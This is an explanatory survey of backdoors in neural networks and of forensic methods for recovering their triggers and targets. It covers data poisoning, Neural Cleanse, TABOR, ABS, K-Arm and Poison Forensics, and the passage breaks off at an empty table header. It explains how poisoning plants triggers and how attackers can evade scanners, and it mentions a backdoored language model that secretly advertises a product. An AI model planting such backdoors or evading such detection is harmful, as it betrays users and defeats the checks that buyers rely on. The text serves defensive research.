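# Forensic analysis of backdoored neural networks: recovering the trigger and the target, and using them to repair the model

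## Backdoors in neural networks and what an investigator tries to recover

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that makes the network produce an output chosen by an attacker, called the target, whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network behaves as expected on inputs without the trigger, so it can pass routine tests and be deployed. Many researchers call backdoors "trojans". In a forensic analysis, an investigator examines the trained model, and sometimes other evidence, and tries to determine what the trigger looks like, which target it produces and how the backdoor got there. The findings then guide the repair.

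The idea dates from August 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described it for image classifiers in *BadNets*. They were concerned about how people obtain neural networks. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so companies often hand the work to a cloud provider, or download a network that someone else trained and adapt it to a related task (transfer learning). Either way, an outsider has set the weights, the numbers that determine what the network does with an input, and the company cannot tell by reading them how the network will treat an untested input.

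### How poisoned training data plants the rule

Suppose a classifier identifies traffic signs in photographs, and an attacker wants it to classify any sign with a small sticker on it as a "lock sign". *BEAGLE* (2023), by Cheng, Tao and colleagues, gives a similar example, in which a speed-limit sign with a small coloured patch is classified as a lock sign.

Suppose the training set holds 10,000 labelled photographs. The attacker copies 1,000 of them at random, pastes the sticker onto each copy, changes the label of each copy to "lock" and adds the copies to the set. Training then runs as usual. An optimiser adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to reduce the total error over everything in the set:

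minimise Σ L(M(x), y) over the clean photographs + Σ L(M(x ⊕ t), y_t) over the poisoned ones

Here M is the model, x a photograph, y its true label, t the trigger, x ⊕ t the photograph with the trigger applied, y_t the target, and L a measure of how far the model's answer is from the label. The optimiser cannot detect that the second sum is malicious. The two sums compete little because ordinary photographs have no sticker, so the same weights can make both small. The poisoned copies show stop signs, speed limits and warnings, and they share little besides the sticker, so the sticker becomes the feature that predicts "lock".

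Gu and colleagues explained why a backdoor should be possible by imagining two networks side by side. One classifies signs, the other looks only for the trigger, and a final layer lets the trigger detector overrule the classifier. An attacker usually cannot deliver this design, because the buyer specifies the network's architecture. The open question was whether a single network with the specified architecture could learn both tasks.

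The main test of the attack used a detector that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers poisoned the detector so that it would classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it had a sticker the size of a Post-it note on it. They did this separately for three stickers.

| Sticker used in training | Average accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs classified as speed limits |
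|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

They also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The share of training data an attacker must poison varies widely. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues succeeded with backdoored images making up 10% of the training set. Later attacks succeeded with as little as 0.005%, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA.

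### Why ordinary testing misses it

A buyer normally tests a model on held-out photographs. None of them has the sticker, so the test measures only the behaviour that the attacker did not change. The average accuracies in the table would satisfy most buyers, and the flower model scores slightly higher than the one without a backdoor.

Accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell in all three poisoned models, by between 3.6 and 12 percentage points. A careful tester might hope to detect a backdoor from this drop, but would need a clean model for comparison, which the buyer lacked. The clue is also unreliable. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues considered checking whether mistakes on clean inputs lean towards one label, and found that this consistently failed on one of their own backdoored models, a traffic-sign classifier.

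Guessing the sticker is not practical either. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, a 10-by-10-pixel square of one solid colour can sit in 46,225 places and have any of about 16.8 million colours. That makes some 776 billion variants, without counting other sizes, shapes or patterns. Many of these would have much the same effect, so the real search is smaller, but still too large to do by hand. Wang and colleagues make the more general point that confirming a network handles a given set of images correctly guarantees nothing about images outside the set.

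### What exactly there is to recover

The behaviour of a backdoored classifier comes down to two conditions:

M(x) = y for nearly all clean inputs x

M(x ⊕ t) = y_t for most inputs x

Each condition has its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the target. The second condition requires this for only "most" triggered inputs because a trigger can be useful without working every time. The yellow square, for example, failed on nearly one stop sign in ten.

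The sticker that makes the network classify every sign as a lock sign triggers a universal backdoor, which works on inputs of every class. A label-specific backdoor works only on inputs of a chosen victim class, such as speed-limit signs. To train a label-specific backdoor, the IARPA programme's test team also pasted the trigger onto signs of other classes and kept their correct labels, so that the network would not learn to respond to the trigger alone. This makes an investigator's job harder, because someone who tests the right sticker only on warning signs will see no effect.

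The target can vary too. In one digit experiment by Gu and colleagues, the trigger raised the predicted digit by one, so the target depended on the input. In a generative language model, the target is a piece of text or a behavior. Reese and colleagues describe a language model that answered the user's question properly and then shifted to advertising a fictional product.

Triggers differ in how they enter the input. A patch trigger replaces pixels or blends with them, which Cheng and colleagues write as

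x ⊕ t = x · (1 − m) + t · m

where t holds the trigger's pixel values and the mask m has a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Where m is 1 the sticker covers the photograph completely, where m is 0 the photograph stays as it was, and a value of 0.3 mixes 30% of the trigger into 70% of the original, as a faint reflection on glass would. Recovering a patch trigger therefore means recovering both t and m, the pattern and its place.

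A transforming trigger applies a function to the whole input, x ⊕ t = F(x; t), where t now stands for the function's settings. Examples include colour filters like those in photo apps and warps too slight for people to notice. Because the trigger changes the whole image, an investigator who looks for a small region, such as a sticker, that accounts for the wrong answer will not find one.

### The comparison with incident forensics

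Security staff have long accepted that some attacks will succeed, and they use digital forensics to investigate those that do. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) describe how an investigation usually runs. After an incident such as an overloaded server or leaked data, investigators gather evidence from the logs, link the events by cause and effect, and trace them back to the root cause. Cheng and colleagues drew the full parallel with backdoored networks, and it is close enough to use in organising the subject.

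An intruder exploits a program by sending it a specially made input, such as a string too long for the memory set aside for it. The program runs on the victim's machine, and the intruder controls only the input. Likewise, a person who puts a sticker on a road sign controls only the input to the classifier in a passing car. The photograph of the stickered sign is the attack input, equivalent to the intruder's string.

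Root-cause analysis traces the exploit to a bug. The corresponding work for the network is trigger recovery, in which the investigator separates the sticker from the sign behind it and shows that the network also classifies other photographs as "lock" when the sticker is applied to them.

Once analysts understand a piece of malware, they can write a signature for it and search other machines before it does harm there. The counterpart for neural networks is a scanner, a procedure that decides whether a model has a backdoor without being given any attack input. Its signature has to describe a kind of trigger, such as "a small solid patch somewhere on the sign", because an attacker targeting another model will have chosen a different sticker from the one recovered.

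Finally, the vendor patches the program. The owner of a network can try to repair it, for example by unlearning, which means retraining it on stickered photographs with their correct labels. The parallel is already weaker here, because a programmer can often show that a patch closes the hole, while Reese and colleagues conclude that repair can reduce the threat but leaves defenders unsure whether the model is clean.

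### Where the comparison breaks down

The guarantee is weaker because a programmer who tracks down an overflow can point to the line of code that fails to check a length, while a network's weights have no such line. Gu and colleagues did find something similar in their traffic-sign detector. Three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that pick out visual features) responded only when the sticker was in the picture. However, the researchers found no filters dedicated to the sticker, and they suspected that the network builds up its sticker detector over several layers.

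Another of their experiments suggests that even the three groups were not wholly separate from the network's processing of clean signs. They multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by twenty and then retrained the network for Swedish signs. Compared with the same procedure without the multiplication, accuracy fell from 61.6% to 45.1% on stickered signs and from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean signs. Shan and colleagues take the general view that specific behaviours do not localise to specific neurons, contrary to earlier speculation. The neurons in the sign detector are a useful clue, but investigators cannot count on removing a backdoor from an arbitrary network by deleting a few groups of neurons.

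A second difficulty is that a recovered trigger may work without being the one the attacker planted. Suppose a search finds a speck of nine bright pixels that makes the network classify every sign as "lock", while the attacker had trained it on a yellow square. The speck is good evidence that the network has a shortcut to "lock", but it can't be relied on to show what to look for on the road. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this from the start, since their method looks for the smallest trigger that works, and the result may be smaller than the original or look different.

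The problem may be more fundamental than imprecise searching. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) constructed triggers that look distinct from the training trigger and reliably activate the same backdoor. They also offer a proof that backdoor training inevitably creates such alternatives. The "only if" therefore looks too strong in Wang and colleagues' definition, under which a backdoor produces its unexpected behaviour if and only if a specific trigger is present. Abad and colleagues also found that defences which remove the training trigger often leave the backdoor intact.

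Finding a trigger that works does not establish sabotage, because ordinary training can also produce backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports these natural backdoors in all 56 models examined.

Two other things can pass for a planted backdoor. A badly trained network may keep mistaking one sign for another without any trigger. An adversarial example is an input that someone altered after training to exploit the mistakes of a network with no backdoor. Such an alteration usually works on only one image, and Wang and colleagues use this to distinguish it from a trigger. However, researchers have also built universal versions that work across many images and behave much like triggers. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout the IARPA programme and often turned out to be ordinary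 misclassifications. The programme's test team responded by making its models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could, but this did not eliminate the confusion.

### Three starting positions

What an investigator can find out depends on which evidence has survived. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), a paper on models that many parties train jointly, classifies earlier forensic methods partly by the evidence they use. Some trace a misclassified input back to poisoned training examples, and others use several triggered inputs to recover the trigger. In a third situation, the investigator has no attack input.

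A buyer who wants to check a model before using it has the model and some clean inputs. Wang and colleagues assume the buyer has a trained network, a set of correctly labelled samples and enough computing power to run tests. The IARPA programme focused on this case because many organisations obtain models from outside and never see the training data.

Nobody has observed an attack, so the investigator must infer the target as well as the trigger. They test each possible output in turn, checking whether some trigger produces it suspiciously easily. For a classifier of 40 signs, this takes 40 searches if the backdoor is universal, or 1,560 if it is label-specific and the search must cover every pair of victim and target classes. Each search also assumes a particular form for the trigger. If the searches find nothing, the model may be clean, or the trigger may have a form they didn't cover.

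**The model and captured attack inputs.** In this case, someone noticed that the model classified a speed-limit sign as a lock sign and saved the images. Cheng and colleagues work with ten attack inputs, about 100 clean inputs, and the labels of the victim and target classes. The investigator does not need to infer the target, having already seen it.

The attack inputs also contain the trigger, but it is mixed with the image of the sign. The investigator could expose the sticker by subtracting the original photograph from each attack input, but does not have the originals. If all ten pictures show speed-limit signs, the investigator also cannot tell from them whether the sticker works on stop signs. Cheng and colleagues assume that all the inputs captured from a model exploit the same backdoor, so the pictures provide little evidence about any second one.

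**The model and its training data.** An owner who trained the model in-house may still have all the training data. Shan and colleagues start from the model, the complete training set and a single misclassified input with its wrong label, so the target is again known. They try to find the poisoned examples that caused the error. With good records of where each example came from, investigators can use the poisoned ones to trace a dishonest data supplier or a breached server. Flagging clean examples could lead to a false accusation, so Shan and colleagues put great weight on avoiding it.

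Poisoned training examples are hard to identify because every example has had some influence on the weights, while a single poisoned photograph usually has little effect. The attack depends on a group of them, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the size of the training set. The investigator also cannot be sure at the outset that the data was poisoned, since a weak model or an adversarial example could have produced the same wrong answer. An attacker may instead have altered the weights directly, a method that Shan and colleagues leave outside their scope. The model could then have a backdoor even if its training data were clean.

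## 2019 to 2021: recovering a trigger by optimisation

In 2019 Wang and colleagues showed that a buyer who has only a network and some clean photographs can look for both the trigger and the target. Their method, Neural Cleanse, keeps the network's weights fixed and uses an optimiser to adjust a sticker on the photographs, whereas training adjusts the weights and leaves the photographs unchanged. Researchers call this kind of search trigger inversion, and several scanners from the next two years build on it.

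### One search for each label

Suppose the buyer suspects that the target is "lock". The search starts from an arbitrary pattern t and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, and then solves

minimise over m and t: Σ L(M(x · (1 − m) + t · m), y) + s · Σ m

The first sum runs over the clean photographs x, and y is the suspected target. L is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to y. A photograph adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gives "lock" a probability of 0.5, and only 0.01 if the probability is 0.99. The second term adds up the mask values, so a solid square of 4 by 4 pixels has size 16. The number s is the amount that each fully covered pixel adds to the total.

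At each step, the optimiser calculates how a small change to each mask value and each colour would alter the total, then adjusts them all slightly to lower it. The attacks known at the time used only solid stickers, but the mask can take any value between 0 and 1 because small changes would be impossible if each pixel could only be covered or uncovered.

If s is close to zero, the search can cover most of each photograph with something resembling a lock sign, which would work on any network and so is not evidence of a backdoor. If s is too high, the loss is lowest when the mask is empty. Wang and colleagues adjust s during the search so that the pattern still converts more than 99% of the clean photographs. According to Cheng and colleagues, s starts low so that the search can find a pattern that works, then rises gradually to shrink it.

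The buyer repeats the search for every label. A classifier of 43 signs yields 43 masks, each about the smallest that the search could find for its label. If one of them is much smaller than the rest, its label is probably the target, for the following reason. Turning any sign into a clean label, such as "no entry", means overcoming everything in the picture that identifies the original sign, and that takes many pixels. For the target, the attacker's sticker already does the job, so the smallest solution cannot be larger than the sticker. Writing δ(y) for the smallest mask that turns all other inputs into label y, Wang and colleagues expect

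δ(target) ≤ size of the planted trigger ≪ δ(y) for every other label y

The first inequality follows from the definition of a universal backdoor, provided that the trigger works on nearly all inputs and the search finds a nearly optimal solution. The second is an assumption about ordinary labels. An untouched label can also have a small shortcut, and much of the later work deals with networks where one does.

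### Deciding when a mask is too small

The buyer now needs a rule for "much smaller than the rest". Take a classifier with ten labels whose searches end with masks of these sizes:

25, 92, 96, 98, 100, 101, 103, 105, 108, 110

The median size is 100.5. The distances from the median, in the same order, are 75.5, 8.5, 4.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 7.5 and 9.5. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 4.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 6.67, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The label with size 25 therefore scores 75.5 / 6.67, or about 11.3.

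Wang and colleagues call this score the anomaly index. They flag a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. The next smallest mask, 92, has an index of only 1.3, so the test flags one label.

The mean and standard deviation, which are 93.8 and 23.5 for these numbers, would work less well. The suspicious label would score only 2.9, because its own small mask inflates the standard deviation. Medians are less sensitive to outliers, but they also fail when there are too many. If the attacker had planted triggers for the five labels with the smallest masks, and all five masks now had size 25, the median would fall to 63 and each of those labels would score 0.7. The test therefore relies on most labels being clean. Wang and colleagues state this assumption and argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden is unlikely to plant many backdoors in one model.

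### How close the recovered triggers came

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks. They made four by poisoning 10% to 20% of the training data, using a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The other two were face recognisers that other researchers had backdoored with a method called Trojan Attack, which does not require the original training data. The attacker chooses some neurons inside a trained network, designs a trigger that excites them strongly, and retrains the network to connect those neurons to the target.

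| Network | Labels | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. The test flagged the true target every time, but it also flagged 23 labels that were not targets in the YouTube Face network and one in Trojan Square. If the scores were normally distributed, about 29 of 1,283 labels would pass the threshold by chance, so 23 is not surprising, although the clean version of the same network had none. Wang and colleagues consider these false flags harmless, because the labels really are easier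 to reach than others and repairing them reduces accuracy only slightly.

Every recovered trigger worked on more than 97.5% of inputs, at least as well as the planted ones, but some looked more like the planted triggers than others. In the four networks trained on poisoned data, the recovered pattern appeared in the right corner and had roughly the right shape, but some pixels were missing and, in the colour networks, many were not white. The PubFig pattern was less than a third of the original's size. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for these differences. The network may never have learned the exact square, and the penalty on size removes any pixel the backdoor does not need.

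In the two Trojan Attack networks, the recovered trigger was in a different part of the image and looked nothing like the original. The two triggers were more alike in the neurons they activated. Wang and colleagues measured the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the backdoor. In the traffic-sign network, these neurons had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 304 with the original trigger and 270 with the recovered one. In the Trojan Square network, the averages were 2.1, 17.1 and 8.1, so the recovered trigger activated the neurons about half as strongly as the original. This similarity matters for repair, which uses the recovered trigger in place of the original.

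### Larger triggers, and more of them

The white squares covered about 1% of the image, which suits a method that looks for small masks. Wang and colleagues therefore enlarged the square in the traffic-sign network step by step. Beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the target's mask was no smaller than those of the clean labels and the test failed. The limit depends on how large a mask is needed to reach a clean label. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the YouTube Face network, which has 1,283 labels, but only up to 18% in the digit network.

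They also planted separate triggers for several targets. In the traffic-sign network, the outlier test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had a trigger. The searches still recovered the right pattern for each target, so an analyst could have found the backdoors by inspecting the patterns, even when the test failed.

When a network had nine square triggers in different positions, all leading to the same target, one search recovered only one of them. The researchers had to repair the network against that trigger and search again, and after three rounds all nine had lost most of their effect. A single successful search therefore does not show that the investigator has found every trigger.

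### TABOR: describing a plausible sticker

A small pattern that works as a trigger may not have been planted. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, ran the Neural Cleanse search on a clean and a backdoored traffic-sign classifier and examined the patterns it found that no attacker had planted. Some were scattered across the image, some were very large, and others had a plausible size and shape but lay across the middle of the sign and hid it. Even when the search found the planted trigger, the recovered pattern sometimes extended well beyond the trigger's edges.

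They added a penalty to the search for each fault:

- **Oversized patterns.** The penalty grows with the total mask and with any colour left outside it.
- **Scattered patterns.** The penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values. A compact block has such differences only along its edges, while scattered dots have them everywhere.
- **Patterns that hide the sign.** The search blanks out the area under the mask and requires the model still to give the photograph's true label. A pattern lying over the number on a speed-limit sign fails.
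- **Patterns with surplus pixels.** The search puts the pattern on an empty background and requires the model still to answer with the target. This favours the pixels that produce the target without help from the photograph.

Guo and colleagues also replaced mask size in the outlier test with a score that combines these properties:

A = log(size) + log(scatter) − log(p₁) − log(p₂) − log(p₃)

Here size and scatter are fractions of their maximum. p₁ is the share of images that the pattern converts to the target, p₂ is the share that the model still classifies correctly when the covered area is blanked out, and p₃ is the share for which the important features alone give the target. A low score suggests a planted trigger. If two patterns differ only in p₂, and it is 0.95 for a pattern in the corner and 0.30 for one that hides the sign, the p₂ term (using natural logarithms) adds 0.05 to the corner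 pattern's score and 1.20 to the other's. The pattern that hides the sign therefore looks less like a planted trigger, even though it is just as small.

Guo and colleagues compared the methods on 40 backdoored networks, 20 for traffic signs and 20 for larger photographs from a 50-class subset of ImageNet. They planted squares and Firefox logos of five sizes in different corners of the images. They measured precision, the share of the recovered area that lies on the planted trigger, and recall, the share of the planted trigger that the search recovered. For an 8-by-8 square at the bottom right of the traffic signs, Neural Cleanse scored 0.58 on both measures, while TABOR reached a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.98.

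On ImageNet, Neural Cleanse never recovered more than 13.5% of the planted trigger's area. TABOR recovered between 28.5% and 93.2% of the area of square triggers, but at most 27.1% for logos. It missed the smallest logo in the bottom left corner almost completely, with a precision of 0.05. Most of TABOR's patterns were in the right place, but an analyst could not have drawn the logo from them.

Guo and colleagues report that TABOR distinguished backdoored from clean networks in all these settings, though it typically flagged some innocent labels as well. They found that Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor. Neural Cleanse did much better in its original tests, where Wang and colleagues detected white squares of up to 14 by 14 pixels on the same traffic-sign data. The two studies used different networks and settings, and both can affect the outcome of these searches.

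TABOR's gains come from describing the trigger more narrowly. Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image, reasoning that an attacker would avoid covering the sign. They do not consider an irregular watermark across the whole photograph, and the penalties on size and scatter would steer the search away from one.

### ABS: starting from a neuron

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, traced the false patterns to the search itself, which has no guidance from inside the network. They planted a backdoor in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that a yellow rectangle made the network classify an image as "airplane". The Neural Cleanse search for "airplane" ended near the yellow rectangle from about 60% of random starting points. From the other 40% it produced something like a wing, which also makes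 the network classify an image as "airplane" but was not planted.

Their alternative, Artificial Brain Stimulation, is named after experiments that apply a current to brain cells and observe the response. The investigator feeds the network a clean photograph and records the activation of every neuron. The investigator then varies one neuron's activation, holding the others in its layer at their recorded values, and watches the outputs. In Liu and colleagues' example, a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary photograph. When its activation is raised to about 70, the output for "car" jumps from 0.1 to 1.2 and exceeds the other outputs.

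This test needs very few photographs, and one clean photograph per label was enough in the experiments. A planted trigger has to work on any input, so the neuron that responds to it should raise the target label's output whatever else is in the picture.

Ordinary neurons can raise an output too, so ABS ranks the neurons. For each neuron and label, it takes the smallest rise in that label's output across all the photographs, since a planted effect should appear in every one. It then subtracts the second-highest label's rise from the highest. Suppose one neuron raises "airplane" by 9 and "ship" by 8, while another raises "airplane" by 6 and the next-highest label by 1. The first scores 1 and probably responds to something that aircraft and ships share. The second scores 5 and is more likely to be part of the backdoor.

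For each of the ten highest-ranked neurons, ABS then searches for a pattern that excites the neuron, changes the rest of its layer as little as possible and has a small mask. This usually fails for an ordinary neuron, because the parts of a picture that excite it also excite many others. If the search does produce a pattern, the investigator pastes it onto clean photographs that the search did not use and counts how many the network assigns to the target.

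Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, far more than earlier studies. On most of the backdoored networks, the recovered pattern converted every held-out photograph. On the three sign detectors that Gu and colleagues had trained with the yellow square, the bomb and the flower, the recovered patterns converted 97%, 77% and 98% of the photographs. On a clean version of the detector, the best pattern converted 5%.

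The gap was sometimes narrower. For some clean CIFAR-10 networks, ABS produced patterns that changed the classification of 80% of photographs to the target class. Two of these patterns, both for the class "deer", resembled antlers. Most deer in the dataset have antlers, and the networks had learned to rely on them. Examining the network's internals reduced the problem of false triggers but did not eliminate it.

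ABS's advantage over Neural Cleanse was largest when few images were available. With triggers covering 6% of the image, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks when it had all 50,000 training images, and 20% when it had one per class.

A weak point of ABS is its assumption that exciting a single neuron is enough to produce the target. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might spread the backdoor over a group of neurons, and that testing groups would enlarge the search enormously. In their experiments, networks had between two and eight compromised neurons on average, and a search starting from any one of them recovered a working trigger. ABS can therefore succeed when several neurons are compromised, but it would fail if no single neuron were sufficient. *FaceHack* (2020), which uses facial characteristics as triggers, argues that ABS would miss its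 backdoors because several neurons respond strongly to them, but its plot of those active neurons does not establish that no single one is sufficient.

### The cost of searching pairs of labels

The backdoors discussed so far are universal, so finding them takes only one search per label. Even so, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per label for the YouTube Face network, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels, and up to 17 days for the larger face networks.

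A search that uses photographs of all classes can fail to recover the trigger of a label-specific backdoor, because the trigger has no effect on most of them. The investigator has to search each ordered pair of victim and target classes separately, since turning a stop sign into a lock sign is a different task from the reverse. There are N(N − 1) such pairs for N classes.

| Classes | Searches for a universal backdoor | Searches for a label-specific backdoor |
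|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 43 | 43 | 1,806 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| 1,283 | 1,283 | 1,644,806 |

At 14.6 seconds per pair, the last figure comes to about 278 days of computing. Wang and colleagues confirmed that searching by pairs works, but they did so only on the digit network, which has 90 pairs.

Neural Cleanse has a faster version for networks with many labels. The first few steps of a search give a rough idea of how small the mask will become, so the method runs about ten steps for every label, then completes the search for the 100 most promising labels and for 100 chosen at random, which are used to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. On the YouTube Face network, this reduced the running time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still identified the target.

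The shortcut can discard the true target if its mask is still large after the first few steps. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from TrojAI, the IARPA programme's scanning competition. After ten steps the target's mask was still larger than most of the others, so the shortcut discarded the target.

ABS does not search label by label, and the computation it needs grows instead with the number of neurons, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. But it also narrows its candidates early. In one TrojAI network, Shen and colleagues found that the neuron carrying the backdoor ranked 134th, while ABS pursued only the top ten.

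### K-Arm: dividing the effort

Shen and colleagues avoided making any final choice at the start. They borrowed a problem from statistics in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to those that have paid well. In K-Arm, each candidate target or pair is an arm, and a play is a short burst of optimisation to shrink the arm's mask while its pattern still converts 99% of the photographs. For N classes, there are N arms for universal backdoors and N(N − 1) for label-specific ones, a total of N², or a million for 1,000 classes.

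Every arm first gets two rounds. After that, the scheduler picks a random arm 30% of the time and otherwise the arm with the highest score:

score = (first mask size − current mask size) / time spent + β / current mask size

The first term rewards fast shrinking and the second rewards a small mask. (The formula in the paper has the two sizes in the first term the other way round, but the accompanying text makes clear that shrinking should raise the score.)

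With β at 100,000, as in the paper, suppose that over 50 seconds one label's mask shrinks from 4,000 to 1,500 and another's from 1,200 to 1,100. The first scores 50 + 67 = 117 and the second 2 + 91 = 93, so the first label is optimised in the next round, although its mask is still larger. A clean label often starts well and then gets stuck. Its score then falls, and the optimisation moves to another label. At the end, Shen and colleagues compare the smallest mask with a fixed limit, 300 for the TrojAI networks, instead of using an outlier test.

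One of two additions that made the method practical was a quick check that removes most arms before optimisation, because giving a million arms even two rounds each would take too long. The check uses a side effect of poisoning. The poisoned photographs still show stop signs and speed limits, so the network learns to associate those signs slightly with the target, and the target tends to rank high among the network's outputs even on clean photographs. Shen and colleagues keep a label as a universal candidate only if it ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean photographs. For ImageNet networks, this left 20 of the 1,000 labels.

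The other addition deals with natural lookalikes such as the antlers. If two signs are similar, a few pixels can turn either into the other, whereas a planted label-specific trigger usually works in one direction only. K-Arm therefore searches a suspicious pair in both directions and gives it a high score only if the reverse direction is much harder.

Shen and colleagues compared the scanners on 3,231 networks from the first four TrojAI rounds, some clean and some with polygon-shaped triggers. The networks classify artificial traffic signs placed on street scenes.

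| Scanner | Accuracy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Seconds per network, rounds 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | – | – | – | over 30,000 |
| Neural Cleanse with shortcut | 71% | 51% | 58% | 55% | 3,210–3,708 |
| TABOR | 80% | 55% | 60% | 60% | over 30,000 |
| ABS | 67% | 62% | 71% | 79% | 525–1,527 |
| K-Arm, scheduler only | 90% | 76% | 79% | 82% | 1,624–1,957 |
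| K-Arm with both additions | – | 89% | 91% | 89% | 204–341 |

Roughly half of the networks in the full collection had a backdoor, so guessing would achieve about 51%. The quick check accounts for most of the time saved, and the comparison of directions accounts for most of the gain in accuracy after round 1. The scheduler alone had already outperformed the exhaustive search in round 1. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the effort Neural Cleanse spends on clean labels. If the optimiser works on a clean label for long enough, it often produces a small natural pattern that looks like a trigger, so longer searches produce more false alarms.

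K-Arm did not solve the problem completely. In about 10% of a sample of backdoored networks, the target never came to have the smallest mask. An attacker who knows about the quick check can also train against it, by keeping the target's rating low on clean photographs. When Shen and colleagues tried this on ten CIFAR-10 networks, detection fell from 100% to 70% at one setting and 40% at a stronger one. The networks' accuracy on clean photographs also fell, from 80.0% to 71.4% and 65.5% respectively, which might well be enough for a buyer to reject them.

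### Knowing what to look for

Each of these scanners depends on assumptions about the trigger. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being a small pattern that is the same in every photograph. TABOR adds the assumptions that the pattern is compact and leaves the sign visible. ABS relies on one neuron being enough to produce the target label, and it has a separate setting for photo filters that searches for the parameters of a simple image transformation instead of a mask. Shen and colleagues restrict their method to triggers of limited size and leave filters to future work, although their competition entry also had to detect some filters.

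Cheng and colleagues observe that, in practice, the operators of such scanners prepare a separate formula and settings for each known kind of attack, run them one after another, and call a network backdoored if any of them yields a working trigger. This suited TrojAI, whose organisers announced the types of trigger and their possible sizes and positions before each round. A buyer who downloads a network from a stranger has no such description. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues measured how much accuracy the scanners lose when the trigger is of a kind they were not set up to find.

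## 2021 to 2024: tracing an incident back to its poisoned data

An owner who trained a model and kept the training data can investigate an attack without assuming anything about the form of the trigger. If the network labelled a photograph of a speed-limit sign "lock", the owner looks for the training photographs that led to the mistake. The owner then knows which data to delete and may be able to identify who supplied it, neither of which is possible from a recovered trigger alone.

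Shan and colleagues released what they believe is the first method for this, Poison Forensics, in October 2021.

### Discarding the innocent photographs

Shan and colleagues tried scoring each training photograph separately with influence functions, which estimate how the model's answer would change if that photograph were missing from the training data. On a CIFAR-10 network with a yellow-square backdoor, both precision (the share of flagged images that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned images that were flagged) were below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

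Poison Forensics therefore tests groups of photographs and discards the innocent ones:

1. For every training photograph x, calculate the gradient of L(M(x), u) with respect to the weights of the final layer. Here u is an uninformative answer that gives every class the same probability. Photographs with similar gradients have had a similar effect on the network.
2. Split the photographs into two groups with similar gradients.
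3. For each group, fine-tune a copy of the network to give the answer u on that group and the recorded labels on all the other training data.
4. Show the attack photograph to the altered copy. If the copy is at least as confident in "lock" as the original network was, discard the group as innocent. Then split the remaining photographs again.

The process ends when no group can be split or discarded, and the remaining photographs are the suspected poison. Shan and colleagues call step 3 "functional unlearning", which is different from the unlearning used to repair a model.

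A training set of 10,000 clean photographs and 1,000 with a sticker shows why step 4 works. If the first group consists of 6,000 clean photographs, removing it raises the stickered share from 9% to 20%, which should strengthen the link between the sticker and "lock". Removing the stickered photographs breaks the link. In the CIFAR-10 network, the loss on the attack image averaged 0.09 at the start (a probability of about 91% for the target), 0.02 after a clean group was removed (about 98%) and 6.91 after the poisoned group was removed (about 0.1%).

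### How accurately it identified the poison

Shan and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 misclassifications for each combination of attack and dataset. For comparison, they also tried to use the trigger to find the poisoned data. They recovered the trigger with Neural Cleanse, then flagged the training examples that activated the network's neurons in much the same way as the trigger did.

| Attack | Training data | Poison Forensics, precision / recall | Through a recovered trigger, precision / recall | Minutes for Poison Forensics |
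|---|---|---|---|---|
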